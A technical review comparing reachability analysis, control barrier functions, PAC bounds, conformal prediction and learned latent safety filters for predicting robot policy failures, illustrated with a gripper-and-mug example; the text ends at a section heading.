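# Predicting Robot Policy Failure Before Execution: Reachability Analysis, Control Barrier Functions, PAC Guarantees and Conformal Prediction Compared

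## What predicting a robot policy's failure means

A robot policy is a rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. Today the rule is usually a neural network trained on recordings of people steering a robot through a task. Its inputs are camera images, joint positions and often a written instruction. Large networks that map images and an instruction to robot actions are called vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Predicting a policy's failure means finding out beforehand that the robot will hit something, drop what it holds, press too hard or never finish the job.

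These policies fail often. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) collected runs of four recent policies on simulated manipulation tasks, with success rates between 48% and 80%.

Four families of methods try to give warnings with some mathematical backing, but what counts as a guarantee differs a good deal between them. Reachability analysis computes which states a robot can get to. A control barrier function gives a condition on each action that keeps the robot inside a safe region. Probably approximately correct (PAC) bounds use trial runs to put an upper limit on how often something can go wrong. Conformal prediction uses past runs to set an alarm threshold with a known error rate.

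### A gripper, an obstacle and a mug

One example illustrates all four methods. A policy whose only input is a camera moves a gripper toward an obstacle at 1 m/s. The arm can brake at 2 m/s², but the policy never brakes harder than 1 m/s². At the end of the run, the gripper grasps a mug, and the contact force must stay below 20 N. Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) set this limit for a grasping experiment in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*.

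An engineer can run the policy and watch it, but the analysis treats it as a black box and doesn't use its internal structure. Sometimes there is no choice. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) considers a buyer whose vendor keeps the network secret, so the buyer can only send in observations and get actions back. Some failure warnings do use the policy's internals, such as the one in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025), which reads the policy's internal encoding of the camera image. *ActProbe* (2026) uses only the output actions.

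The restriction already matters for the two braking figures. The arm can brake at 2 m/s², a figure available from a data sheet. The policy brakes at 1 m/s², and anyone who cannot look inside it has to infer that figure from runs or take it on trust. At some distances, the arm could still stop in time but this policy will not stop it.

A dynamics model describes how an action changes the state of the robot and its surroundings. For the approach, the state needs only two numbers, the distance *d* to the obstacle and the speed *v*. If the arm brakes at a rate *a*, which can be anywhere from 0 to 2 m/s², then over a short time Δt the distance falls by *v*·Δt and the speed by *a*·Δt. The grasp is harder to model because the force on the mug depends on properties such as its mass, its friction and the state of contact. An image can show the mug's shape and still leave these uncertain, as Gao, Gautam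 and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of the field.

The failure set is the set of states that count as failure. Here it contains every state in which the gripper touches the obstacle or the contact force is at least 20 N. A policy can avoid these states and still not complete its task. For example, a gripper that halts a metre short of the obstacle and stays there never enters the failure set, but it doesn't deliver the mug either. GS and colleagues therefore count a run as failed if the policy misses its goal or if its safety violations add up to more than an allowed budget. Otherwise, a policy could look perfectly safe by ending every run immediately. The statistical methods can work with either definition because they only need each run to be labelled a success or a failure.

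A rollout, also called an episode, is one complete run of the policy in simulation or on hardware. The policy works in a closed loop, where each action moves the robot and the objects, which changes the next camera image, and the next action depends on that image. A small error in the first second therefore changes every later input, so checking the policy's output for one image at a time is not enough to judge it.

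Many recent policies close this loop only periodically. They output an action chunk, a short sequence of actions, instead of a single action. In the notation of *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), the policy predicts h actions, and the robot carries out the first k before the policy takes in a new observation. If those k actions last 0.2 seconds, the gripper in the example travels 20 cm based on an old image.

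### Before deployment, before an episode, before the next movement

The literature uses "failure prediction" for answers to three questions that arise at different times.

Before deployment, predicting failure means estimating how often the policy will fail. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) estimates one number, the policy's average performance over environments drawn at random from some population, with a confidence interval. Because hardware runs are slow, some researchers try to estimate this number without them. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) uses a generative model to edit ordinary camera images to show altered surroundings, then estimates the success rate from the edited images with an anomaly detector fitted to the policy. Over more than 500 hardware trials in twelve altered conditions, the predicted rates differed from the real ones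 by less than 0.19 on average. That is accurate enough to find the conditions that hurt a policy badly, but much too coarse to tell a 5% failure rate from a 15% one.

World models, learned models that predict future observations from planned actions, can also be used to predict failure. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six policies by giving a world model the first image and the policy's action sequence from each of 90 sessions, then having a language model judge the generated videos. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983, but six policies is a small sample. A closed-loop policy also picks its later actions from later images, so its full action sequence exists only after it has run somewhere. The result therefore supports ranking policies more than forecasting a particular run.

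Predicting a robot policy's failure means judging from the initial scene, before the robot moves, whether the policy will fail. The answer is generally a probability, because many policies sample their actions at random and can either succeed or fail from the same scene. *Experience-Guided Initiation Search for Learned Skills in Skill Composition* (2026) uses the probability that a frozen policy succeeds given the surroundings and the starting configuration, and notes that each rollout yields only one noisy observation of it. In a simulator, this probability can be estimated by repeated trials. *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (2026) restarts the policy M times from the same saved state and takes K/M as the estimate, where K is the number of successes. Repeating a trial is harder on a real robot, because the first attempt can move the objects.

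A scene's resemblance to the policy's training data may not reliably predict success. *N2M* (2025) learned from rollouts which starting positions suit a given policy, and the best ones did not necessarily match those in the training data. Another method requires access to the policy's network. In *Learning to Move from and for Manipulation Policies* (2026), the policy computes an action sequence from a candidate position without the robot executing it, and a simple classifier estimates the chance of success from the network's internal activity.

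The third question comes up during the run, either before the next action chunk or a fixed time before the failure. A failure predictor here takes the rollout so far and outputs whether it will end in failure. Farid and colleagues built one for a drone that needs about half a second to stop. The predictor receives 20 images a second, so a useful warning has to come at least ten images before the crash.

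Many methods with "failure prediction" in their name produce no output until the robot has started executing the task. The terminology doesn't identify them, since Römer and colleagues speak of prediction and Agia of detection, yet both define the task as judging, from the run so far, whether the policy will fail if it continues. These methods also differ in how far ahead they predict. Liu and colleagues observe that many monitors estimate risk from what is already visible, although a run can still look normal when the policy proposes the chunk of actions that will make it fail. Their method predicts a compressed representation of the scene after the proposed chunk and scores it before the robot executes that chunk, so the prediction covers one chunk at most.

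Someone deciding whether to install the arm needs the first answer. The emergency stop requires the third, because even a precise failure rate doesn't show when to stop the arm.

### Misses and false alarms

A failure predictor can miss a failure or raise a false alarm. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of failed rollouts for which no warning came in time. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of successful rollouts in which a warning came anyway. Both rates are calculated over whole rollouts. Farid and colleagues count a successful rollout as a false alarm if a warning comes at any step, so a long rollout gives the predictor many chances to err.

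Merging the two into one figure, the share of rollouts judged correctly, can favor a predictor that misses every failure. Farid and colleagues show this with a small calculation. A robot observes a number o but not a second number e, and both are drawn independently and uniformly from between −1 and 1. The run fails if o + e is at least 1, which happens in 12.5% of cases. When o is 0.8, failure still requires e to be at least 0.2, and the chance of that is only 40%. Even when o is 1, its highest possible value, the chance of failure is just one half. A predictor that aims to be right as often as possible will therefore predict success every time. It is right in 87.5% of rollouts, which no predictor can beat, but it misses every failure. More data would not change this, because the problem is the choice of accuracy as the target.

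Liu and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so a predictor that always answers "success" gets only 50%. It is still better to see the two rates separately, because a missed failure may break the mug or the arm, while a false alarm stops a run that would have gone well.

Rare failures also make false alarms a bigger problem, because they can outnumber the correct warnings. Suppose a policy fails in 10 of 1,000 runs, and a predictor has a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 10%. It catches 9 of the 10 failures and interrupts 99 good runs, so only one warning in twelve is correct.

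Papers also differ on what counts as a warning "in time". Agia counts a warning at any step of a failed run as a success for the detector and reports the detection time separately. Farid and colleagues require the warning to come before the failure, but the moment of failure is hard to define if the gripper fumbles the mug for twenty seconds. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses either the last time the hand let the object slip or the time by which 90% of successful runs had completed a stage that the failed run never reached, whichever is earlier. Other definitions would be just as defensible, and this alone makes miss rates from different papers hard to compare.

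### What a guarantee covers

Reachability analysis and control barrier functions aim at a guarantee for every state and every disturbance that the dynamics model allows. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to check robot policies, describes a barrier-function proof as one that holds for every trajectory the dynamics can produce. The guarantee involves no probability, but it depends on the model being accurate. For example, a proof might show that a gripper will not hit an obstacle if it starts with enough room and its brakes deliver 2 m/s². If worn brakes deliver only 1.5 m/s², the proof no longer applies. Farid and colleagues object that such methods typically need an explicit description of the uncertainty, such as a bound on motor noise or a minimum gap between obstacles, which is often not available in real environments.

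A PAC guarantee covers most new runs, with high confidence over the data. GS and colleagues, for instance, count the failures in a batch of trial runs and compute an upper bound on the true failure rate. A buyer might accept the policy if that bound is at most 5% at 90% confidence. The 5% limits the failure rate in future runs, and the 90% is the minimum probability that a batch of trial runs gives a bound that is not too low. If a hundred laboratories each tested the same policy with their own trial runs, on average no more than ten would compute a bound that is too low. A laboratory cannot tell whether its own bound is too low, but it can raise the confidence to 99% by doing more runs or accepting a looser bound.

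Conformal prediction's guarantee for a new run holds on average over the calibration data, the past runs used to set the threshold. Suppose a hundred laboratories each calibrate an alarm for an error rate of 5%. Averaged over all of them, the error rate is at most 5%, but one laboratory's alarm may err in 3% of runs and another's in 8%. When Farid and colleagues simulated this on their two-number problem, the average met the 5% target while many individual predictors exceeded it. This is a weakness for someone with a single set of calibration runs. However, conformal prediction needs less data, because its slack shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N for N runs, compared with 1/√N for the PAC bounds that Farid and colleagues use.

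Both statistical guarantees apply to a run drawn at random from the population, not to the particular scene in front of the robot. A policy with a 5% failure rate could crash every time at one obstacle position in twenty.

### Independent and exchangeable runs

The statistical guarantees also depend on how the runs were collected. PAC bounds require independent runs from one fixed population, so one run's outcome must give no information about the next, and the conditions must come from the same source each time. GS and colleagues explain that in a simulator, this means resetting before every run and drawing a new random starting state and new sensor and motor noise. Doing this on hardware takes more discipline. Ten consecutive runs with the same mug on the same spot under the same lamp provide much less evidence than ten independent runs.

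The sample size is the number of rollouts. A ten-second rollout at 20 images a second produces 200 images, but each is nearly a copy of the one before, so they are far from independent. Farid and colleagues therefore give each rollout a single label and treat it as one data point.

Conformal prediction needs only exchangeability, meaning that the calibration runs and the new run could come in any order without changing their joint probability. Independent samples from one population meet this condition, but so do some dependent ones. Suppose a technician takes twenty mugs out of a box in random order, one per run, and puts none back. The runs are not independent, because each draw changes which mugs remain, but every order was equally likely. Researchers sometimes use this weaker condition without using conformal prediction. For example, *Memory Without Curation* (2026) pools success counts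 from different tasks and acknowledges that this treats the outcomes as exchangeable, not as strictly independent draws from one population.

Wan and colleagues name two common ways to break exchangeability: keeping only the runs that the predictor scored well, and retraining the policy after calibration. If an engineer calibrates the gripper's alarm in January and retrains the policy in February to brake earlier, the February runs come from a different population, and the 5% figure won't hold again until someone collects new calibration runs.

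## Reachability analysis when a dynamics model is available

A simulation shows where the gripper ends up from one starting distance and one speed. Reachability analysis does this for a whole set of starting states at once. The forward reachable set contains every state the system can reach from those starting states within a given time. If the dynamics model is correct and no state in the reachable set lies in the failure set, no run from those starting states can fail within that time.

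The calculation can also run backward from the failure set to the states that lead into it, which form the backward reachable set.

### Following a set of states forward

An engineer first chooses the starting states, for example all distances between 0.6 and 0.8 m at a speed of 1 m/s. A program then bounds the weakest and hardest braking the policy could output anywhere in that set. It uses the dynamics model to compute which states this range of actions could lead to one time step later. If the new set of states overlaps the failure set, the program reports a possible failure. Otherwise it repeats these steps from the new set until it reaches the end of the time horizon.

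Bounding the network's output is the difficult step. Testing many inputs isn't enough, because the worst input may lie between two tested ones. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) uses CROWN, which computes bounds from the network's weights. CROWN encloses every nonlinear unit between two straight lines. For example, the ReLU, a common unit, outputs zero for a negative input x and x itself for a positive one. If x lies between −1 and 1, the output is at least zero and at most (x + 1)/2. Combining such lines through all the layers gives two linear functions of the network's input that always enclose the true output.

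This analysis requires the network's weights, so a buyer cannot run it if the vendor keeps them secret. Camera input adds another difficulty, because the network takes in an image while the sets contain distances and speeds. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) faced this problem with a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. They reused a generative network that earlier researchers had trained to produce a runway image from the aircraft's position and heading. Together, the two networks map a state to a steering command. The earlier researchers had shrunk the images from 200 × 360 pixels in colour to 8 × 16 in grey to make the analysis feasible. The proof covers only images that the generative network can produce, so a puddle that never appears in them could still mislead the real controller.

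### How over-approximation causes false alarms

For most nonlinear systems, a program cannot compute the reachable set exactly, so it computes an over-approximation, a larger set that is certain to contain the true one. If the larger set does not overlap the failure set, neither does the true set. With a correct model, the analysis therefore misses no failure within the time horizon, but it can raise false alarms because the overlap may consist entirely of states the robot never reaches.

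For example, the gripper needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop from speed *v* at a constant braking rate *a*. Suppose the policy brakes at 1 m/s² as soon as the obstacle is 0.6 m away, and the runs start at 1 m/s from between 0.6 and 0.8 m away. After 0.2 seconds, the run that started farthest away has just reached 0.6 m and is still moving at 1 m/s. The run that started closest has braked the whole time and is at 0.42 m, moving at 0.8 m/s. Every run will stop 10 cm short of the obstacle.

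The simplest way to store this set is as a box, with one range of distances and one range of speeds. The box includes a state in which the gripper is at 0.42 m and still moving at 1 m/s. No run reaches that state, because the closer runs are also the slower ones. From there the policy would need 0.5 m to stop, so the program reports a possible collision.

Other shapes preserve more of the link between distance and speed. A zonotope is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding a few fixed vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. In two dimensions it can be a slanted strip. A strip half a centimetre wide holds all the runs above, and from every state in it the robot stops at least 9 cm short of the obstacle, so the false alarm disappears. A polynomial zonotope also allows products and powers of the coefficients, so its edges can curve. *Serving Time* (2023)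 uses polynomial zonotopes for an arm that carries loose objects, and encloses the contact forces on the objects as well as the arm's positions. A star set restricts the coefficients with linear inequalities, which suits ReLU networks because each unit behaves differently on the two sides of a linear boundary.

A Taylor model describes each state as a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval that contains the error. The interval, called the remainder, grows with every calculation. Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, give the rule for multiplying two Taylor models with polynomials *p*₁ and *p*₂ and remainders *I*₁ and *I*₂:

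new remainder = range(*p*₁) · *I*₂ + range(*p*₂) · *I*₁ + *I*₁ · *I*₂

If both polynomials range from 0 to 2 and both remainders are ±0.01, the product has a remainder of ±0.0401, about four times as large. Le and colleagues analyse controllers that compute each action by gradient descent, an optimisation method that improves a guess in small steps. For a cart balancing a pole, the formula for one component of the gradient has 31,158 terms in its numerator, so the remainder can grow at many points in the calculation.

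Over-approximation errors also accumulate from one control step to the next. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and computed which cells the aircraft could move to from each one. They then traced these moves backward from the cells off the runway. They could verify 90% of the state space as safe at one control action per second, 76% at 10 and none at 100. The share fell because each action added another over-approximation, even though a faster controller usually steers better in practice.

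To fix this, they treated the controller as acting continuously and replaced the network in each cell with a linear formula plus an error margin. This brought the verified share back to 84%, but this isn't a complete proof, because verification tools could neither confirm nor refute the error margin in around 80% of the cells.

### Working backward from the failure set

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability assigns a number to every state instead of propagating a shape. It starts from a margin function *l*(*s*), which is positive outside the failure set and zero or negative inside it. For the approach to the obstacle, *l* can simply be the distance *d*. The value *V*(*s*) is the smallest margin that will occur from state *s* onward if the controller always chooses the best action. With *f*(*s*, *a*) for the state that follows *s* under action *a*, it satisfies

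*V*(*s*) = min{ *l*(*s*), max over *a* of *V*(*f*(*s*, *a*)) }

The smallest margin from now on is the lower of the margin now and the smallest margin later. A program starts with *V* = *l* at every point on a grid of states and repeatedly applies this rule to every point. After *n* passes, *V* is zero or negative wherever failure is unavoidable within *n* time steps. Once the values stop changing, the states where *V* is zero or negative form the backward reachable set for the best possible controller.

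*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) uses a continuous-time version that includes disturbances such as wind or model error. The controller picks the action that maximizes the value, and the calculation then assumes the disturbance that minimizes it. A state counts as safe only if some controller avoids failure under the worst disturbance.

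A fixed policy π has no choice of action, so the maximum disappears:

*V*_π(*s*) = min{ *l*(*s*), *V*_π(*f*(*s*, π(*s*))) }

*V* shows whether any controller could avoid the failure, while *V*_π shows whether this policy will. For the gripper, the best controller brakes at 2 m/s² and stops in a distance of *v*²/4, so *V* = *d* − *v*²/4. If the policy brakes at its limit of 1 m/s² from now on, it stops in *v*²/2, so *V*_π = *d* − *v*²/2. At 1 m/s, the best controller needs 0.25 m and the policy needs 0.5 m, or more if it brakes late.

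| Distance at 1 m/s | *V* | *V*_π | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m | 0.35 m | 0.10 m | The policy stops 10 cm short |
| 0.4 m | 0.15 m | −0.10 m | The policy hits the obstacle, though hard braking would prevent it |
| 0.2 m | −0.05 m | −0.30 m | Every controller hits the obstacle |

Between 0.25 and 0.5 m, the policy will fail even though the failure is avoidable. From 0.4 m, for example, it brakes too gently and reaches the obstacle at about 0.45 m/s. A failure predictor is most useful in this range because its warning is correct and someone can still act on it. An alarm that uses only *V* doesn't sound until braking can no longer prevent the failure.

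The formulas also give the time left to react. After 0.37 seconds of the policy's gentle braking from 0.4 m, the gripper is 10 cm from the obstacle and moving at 0.63 m/s. Stopping from that speed at 2 m/s² takes the full 10 cm, so an emergency stop has to take effect before then. If the policy acts in chunks of 0.2 seconds, only one more chunk can finish within those 0.37 seconds.

Computing *V* requires only the dynamics model, so it works for any black-box policy but doesn't show how that particular policy behaves. Computing *V*_π also requires the policy's action at every grid point. An engineer can get these actions by querying the policy, without its weights, if they can supply the right input for each point. For a camera policy, that means a realistic image for each one. Queries at grid points don't show what the policy does between them, so a proof for the whole state space again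 requires bounds on the network.

### Errors in the state estimate

A controller that works from camera images acts on an estimate of the state *s*, and that estimate can be wrong. Lin and colleagues treat the estimation error *e* as another disturbance. The controller acts on *s* + *e*, and they assume the worst *e* within a stated bound. They treat the controller, camera and estimator as one system whose only inputs are disturbances and errors.

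They first applied it to an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s that must stay within 10 m of the centreline. A neural network estimates the aircraft's offset and heading from images, and a short formula converts the estimates into a turning rate. The grid had 101 points in each of three dimensions, and a graphics processor computed the values for a 20-second horizon in at most two seconds. An aircraft that starts on the centreline provably stays on the runway if the estimation errors stay within a bound that covers 99.68% of the errors observed on test images. If the bound is widened to cover 99.7%, the original controller fails in the worst case. Other settings of the same formula remain safe at that level, so the calculation can also help engineers choose settings.

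The proof holds even if the errors take their worst values at every moment, which real errors rarely do. But the error bound comes from flight simulator images, and a real runway in rain could produce larger errors that the proof wouldn't cover.

A second test used a rover that drives at 1 m/s in the dark. Its position error can grow by 0.1 m in each direction for every second since it last switched on its headlights. Lin and colleagues analysed both a conventional planner and a neural network trained to imitate it. Bounding the controllers' outputs over the grid took about 30 minutes, and computing the values took another 20 seconds. The network's unsafe region was larger than the planner's, partly because the imitation is imperfect and partly because the bounds on the network are loose. Some of the extra unsafe states are probably false alarms caused by the loose bounds, but the method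 cannot separate the two causes.

For the planner, they also ran 10,000 simulations from each grid point with random errors and recorded the worst outcome. The simulations missed many unsafe states that the calculation found. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, call the search for a run that breaks a requirement falsification. Falsification can prove that a policy fails, but finding no failure doesn't prove that the policy is safe.

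Lin and colleagues then compared their grid method with NNV 2.0, a toolbox that propagates star sets through the network and zonotopes through the dynamics. They tested both on a network with two layers of 128 units that steered a rover toward a single round obstacle. The toolbox's unsafe region was 1.86 times as large as the grid method's for a horizon of 0.5 seconds and 3.17 times as large for 2.5 seconds. At the longer horizon, the grid method classified more than two thirds of the toolbox's unsafe region as safe. The toolbox put a new box around its set at every step, and each box added states that the next step had to propagate, a problem known as the wrapping effect. Turning the boxes off lowered the ratio at one second from 2.38 to 2.04, but beyond one second there were too many sets to compute.

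The grid method was also faster, taking about 27 seconds on one graphics processor compared with 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, although the different hardware makes the times hard to compare. However, Kousik, Vaskov and colleagues (2018), in *Bridging the gap between safety and real-time performance in receding-horizon trajectory design*, point out that the numerical solution is not proven to be an over-approximation. The guarantee applies to the exact value function, and the values computed on a grid may be slightly too optimistic.

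### From a grid to 72 dimensions

The bigger problem with grids is that their size grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The taxiing grid has about a million points, but a six-dimensional grid with 100 points per dimension has 10¹², which take up four terabytes at four bytes each. At the same resolution, an arm with seven joints needs 10²⁸ points to cover its joint angles and speeds, and the mug adds more dimensions. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to approximate the value function, but an approximation alone does not provide the proof.

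Propagating sets forward avoids the grid. Shen and Chou combine CROWN bounds for the networks with Taylor models for the dynamics. They limit the polynomials to simple forms, so the memory needed to store a set grows with the square of the number of dimensions. Earlier tools converted the Taylor model to a box before bounding the network, which loses the link between variables, just as drawing a box around the gripper runs does. Shen and Chou instead keep the model's linear part throughout.

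Shen and Chou's largest test had six quadrotors linked by spring-like forces, with 72 state dimensions. Computing the reachable sets for two seconds of flight took 0.20 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 0.14 seconds for a single quadrotor with 12 dimensions. To check how loose the sets were, they simulated 100,000 runs. The computed sets were on average 1.37 times as wide in position as the spread of those runs. Simulations rarely produce the most extreme possible trajectories, so the true excess is probably smaller.

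An arm with ten joints gave looser results, even though it has only 40 dimensions. In one direction, the computed range of positions for the end of the arm was almost twice as wide as the simulated range. Dividing the starting set into 512 pieces and analysing them in parallel reduced the ratio to 1.44 but raised the run time from 0.05 to 0.39 seconds. The number of dimensions alone is therefore a poor predictor of how many false alarms to expect.

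Long horizons remain difficult. For one quadrotor with a neural controller, making the horizon five times as long raised the ratio of computed to simulated set volume from 1.9 to 18.6. These ratios exclude the 42% of test trajectories for which the computed set became infinite. An infinite set overlaps every failure set, so the analysis raises an alarm whatever the robot does. Splitting the starting set reduced the share of infinite sets to 24% and the volume ratio to 6.2.

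Shen and Chou also tested a non-prehensile manipulation task, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a goal without grasping it. The state has five numbers, three for the block's position and angle and two for the pusher's position. They trained a neural network dynamics model on simulated pushes, and their planner penalised any plan whose reachable set entered a forbidden area. An ordinary planner with a less carefully trained model once placed the pusher so close to the block that an unintended contact ruined the run. In simulation, the reachability planner succeeded more often under large disturbances and about equally often under small ones. It also ran on a real Kuka arm, choosing a new plan about ten times a second, but Shen and Chou present that trial as a demonstration and give no success rate.

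The guarantee in this task holds for the learned dynamics model, so the real block can leave the computed set if it slides farther than the network predicts. Shen and Chou suggest adding a margin for the model's error, which conformal prediction could supply, but the guarantee would then depend on data as well as on the model. They also name contact-rich dynamics as an open problem, since their method mainly targets smooth models and motion can jump at impact.

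They succeeded partly because they trained the networks to be easier to verify. Penalising large reachable sets during training made the sets much tighter and only slightly reduced performance. This method requires control over training, which someone evaluating a finished policy doesn't have.

### Checking a plan instead of the policy

A plan specifies what the robot will do, so checking it doesn't require the weights of the network that proposed it. Kousik and colleagues use this in reachability-based trajectory design (RTD), a method for wheeled robots. Before the robot moves, they describe a family of plans by a few parameters, such as speed and turning rate, and compute a forward reachable set. This set contains the robot's motion under every plan in the family, including the robot's error in following the plan. While the robot drives, each obstacle its sensors detect rules out some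 parameter values, and the planner chooses among the rest.

Every plan ends with the robot braking to a stop, so if the planner finds no safe new plan in time, the robot completes the previous one and stops safely. The sensors must detect obstacles far enough ahead for this to work, and the proof assumes that the obstacles stand still. Kousik and colleagues tested RTD among randomly placed boxes on a Segway at up to 1.25 m/s, with a new plan every 0.5 seconds, and on a small car-like rover at 1.5 m/s, with a new plan every 0.375 seconds. They report that the robots remained safe in dozens of hardware runs and thousands of simulations.

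An action chunk is a short plan, so the same idea works for the gripper with its black-box policy. Suppose the next chunk keeps the gripper moving at 1 m/s for 0.2 seconds. The gripper travels 0.2 m during the chunk and needs another 0.25 m to stop with full braking. If the obstacle is more than 0.45 m away, the robot can safely carry out the chunk, whatever the policy would do afterwards. If the obstacle is closer, the robot brakes instead. This check prevents a collision without predicting whether the policy would cause one.

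Wan and colleagues describe two systems that apply such checks to policies during training. RTS computes reachable sets in advance, as RTD does, and replaces the policy's unsafe plans with safe ones. The other system, by Thumm and Althoff, protects a simulated person next to a robot arm by allowing an action only if the arm can stop completely before the person could come within its range. The policy also learned better, because collisions no longer cut its training runs short.

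ARMOUR extends this approach from wheeled robots to arms whose mass and inertia the engineer knows only to within a range. For the gripper holding a mug, that would cover uncertainty about the mug's weight, but it wouldn't by itself show whether the fingers press too hard.

In narrow spaces, over-approximation can rule out every plan, including safe ones. If a robot has to pass through a gap only slightly wider than itself, a reachable set that is a few centimetres too large touches the sides. *Goal-Reaching Trajectory Design Near Danger with Piecewise Affine Reach-avoid Computation* (Chung, Jung and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a method named PARC, which works backward from the goal to compute starting states and plans that are guaranteed to reach it without touching an obstacle. To preserve this guarantee, PARC keeps its set slightly too small. Its planning model consists of linear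 pieces, for which a program can calculate sets very tightly. In simulation, Chung and colleagues used PARC to plan a car's drift into a parking space, where the tyres slide and the margins are small.

PARC still requires a hand-written planning model. *Guaranteed Reach-Avoid for Black-Box Systems through Narrow Gaps via Neural Network Reachability* (2024) replaces it with a ReLU network that learns from recorded trajectories how the robot moves under each plan. A ReLU network is also piecewise linear, so the same kind of calculation applies. The method, NeuralPARC, can therefore analyse a robot together with a black-box controller. The tests included drift parking and steering a surface vessel with a neural policy under large disturbances.

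This analysis uses the weights of the fitted network, so the robot's own controller can stay secret. However, the proof depends on how closely the fitted network matches the robot's real motion. Recorded trajectories show the mismatch only at the states they contain. Bounding it at all other states requires a further assumption, such as a limit on how fast the error can change from one state to the next.

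## Reachable sets learned from data and camera images

NeuralPARC learns a robot's motion from recordings, but someone has to describe the robot and its obstacles with a few measured numbers. For many household failures, nobody knows which numbers to use. If a robot lifts an open bag of sweets by the wrong end, the outcome depends on the folds of the bag and the position of every sweet inside. A camera doesn't show these details, though it does show any sweets that spill onto the table.

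In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) replaced the missing equations with a world model and computed the value function inside it. They call the result a latent safety filter. A safety filter checks each action a policy proposes and replaces any it classifies as unsafe.

### Computing the value function inside a world model

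The world model has two parts. An encoder compresses the camera images and joint positions into a list of numbers, the latent state *z*. A transition model takes *z* and an action and predicts the next latent state. Both learn from recorded runs, which must include failures, because the model can't predict a spill without data on spills.

A person then labels the recorded images as safe or failed. A small network, the failure classifier, learns from these labels to output a positive number for safe latent states and a negative number for failed ones. This output, *ℓ*(*z*), replaces the distance to the obstacle in the Hamilton-Jacobi recursion. The next state becomes *z*′, the latent state that the world model predicts after action *a*, and the rest of the recursion stays the same.

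The latent state was too large for a grid, with 544 numbers in the simplest simulation and almost 100,000 on the real robot. Nakamura and colleagues instead trained a neural network to approximate *V* by reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. All the trials took place inside the world model, so training the filter caused no real spills. The training also produced a safety policy, which picks the action with the highest value.

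During a run, the filter predicts the latent state that the policy's proposed action would lead to and computes that state's value. If the value is above a threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the safety policy takes over. The threshold should be zero in theory, but Nakamura and colleagues set it to 0.3 on the real robot to allow for errors and delays. The filter needs only the proposed action from the policy, so the policy can be a black box, or even a person steering the arm by hand.

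### Toppled blocks and spilled sweets

In the first test, a simulated car had to avoid a round obstacle using camera images, and a grid calculation supplied the true value function to check the results against. The filter classified 0.3% of all states as safe when they were unsafe, and 2.1% as unsafe when they were safe. From 250 starting states where a perfect controller avoids the obstacle, the safety policy avoided it 240 times. A version trained on the car's true position avoided it 246 times.

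In the second simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. The policy alone toppled a red block in 36% of 50 runs, and adding the filter reduced this to 20%. The remaining filtered runs all completed the task. Another filter, which used the same world model but estimated the risk of failure, reduced the rate to 22%, but only by leaving 70% of the runs unfinished.

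In one recorded failure, the value function turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip. The classifier did not flag the run until step 28, when they had fallen over.

The hardware test used a Franka arm and an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 runs: 1,000 random movements, 150 careful lifts and 150 spills. To get a policy that spilled reliably, Nakamura and colleagues trained one on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was sealed from the inside. This policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills were a single Skittle, and the fourth was 24% of the bag. A well-trained policy spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter didn't seem to interfere with it.

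### How the guarantee is lost

Even an exact solution of the recursion would prove safety only for the motion the world model predicts and the failures the classifier detects. A real bag can move differently, and the classifier can miss a spill. The value network adds its own errors. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that, for these reasons, their implementation has no formal assurance.

Two changes to the recursion weaken it further. The world model in the simulations predicts a range of possible next states, and the recursion averages their values. If nine of ten predicted states have a value of +1 and the tenth has a value of −1, the average is 0.8 and the action passes, although a worst-case calculation would reject it.

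The other change is a discount factor *γ* below 1, which makes the training converge:

*V*(*z*) = (1 − *γ*) *ℓ*(*z*) + *γ* min{ *ℓ*(*z*), max over *a* of *V*(*z*′) }

Suppose *ℓ* is +1 in every safe state and −1 after a failure, and the robot cannot avoid failing in *n* steps. The formula then gives *V* = 1 − 2*γ*ⁿ. With *γ* = 0.95, the value is negative only if the failure is at most 13 steps away, which is less than a second at the Franka test's 15 actions per second. A *γ* closer to 1 extends this range.

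The transition model seems to have caused the clearest failures on hardware. Nakamura and colleagues replayed a movement known to spill the sweets, using bags the filter had never been trained on. Changing the colour of the Skittles bag did not affect the filter's performance, and neither did putting a black cloth on the table. M&M's bags are stiffer, and the filter failed to prevent spills from two of the three kinds. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the similar bags but the transition model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves. If so, a familiar-looking scene is weak evidence that the predictions will be right.

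Gaps in the data can also make a filter too cautious. When the car's world model was trained without examples of right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle.

### Counting unfamiliar predictions as failures

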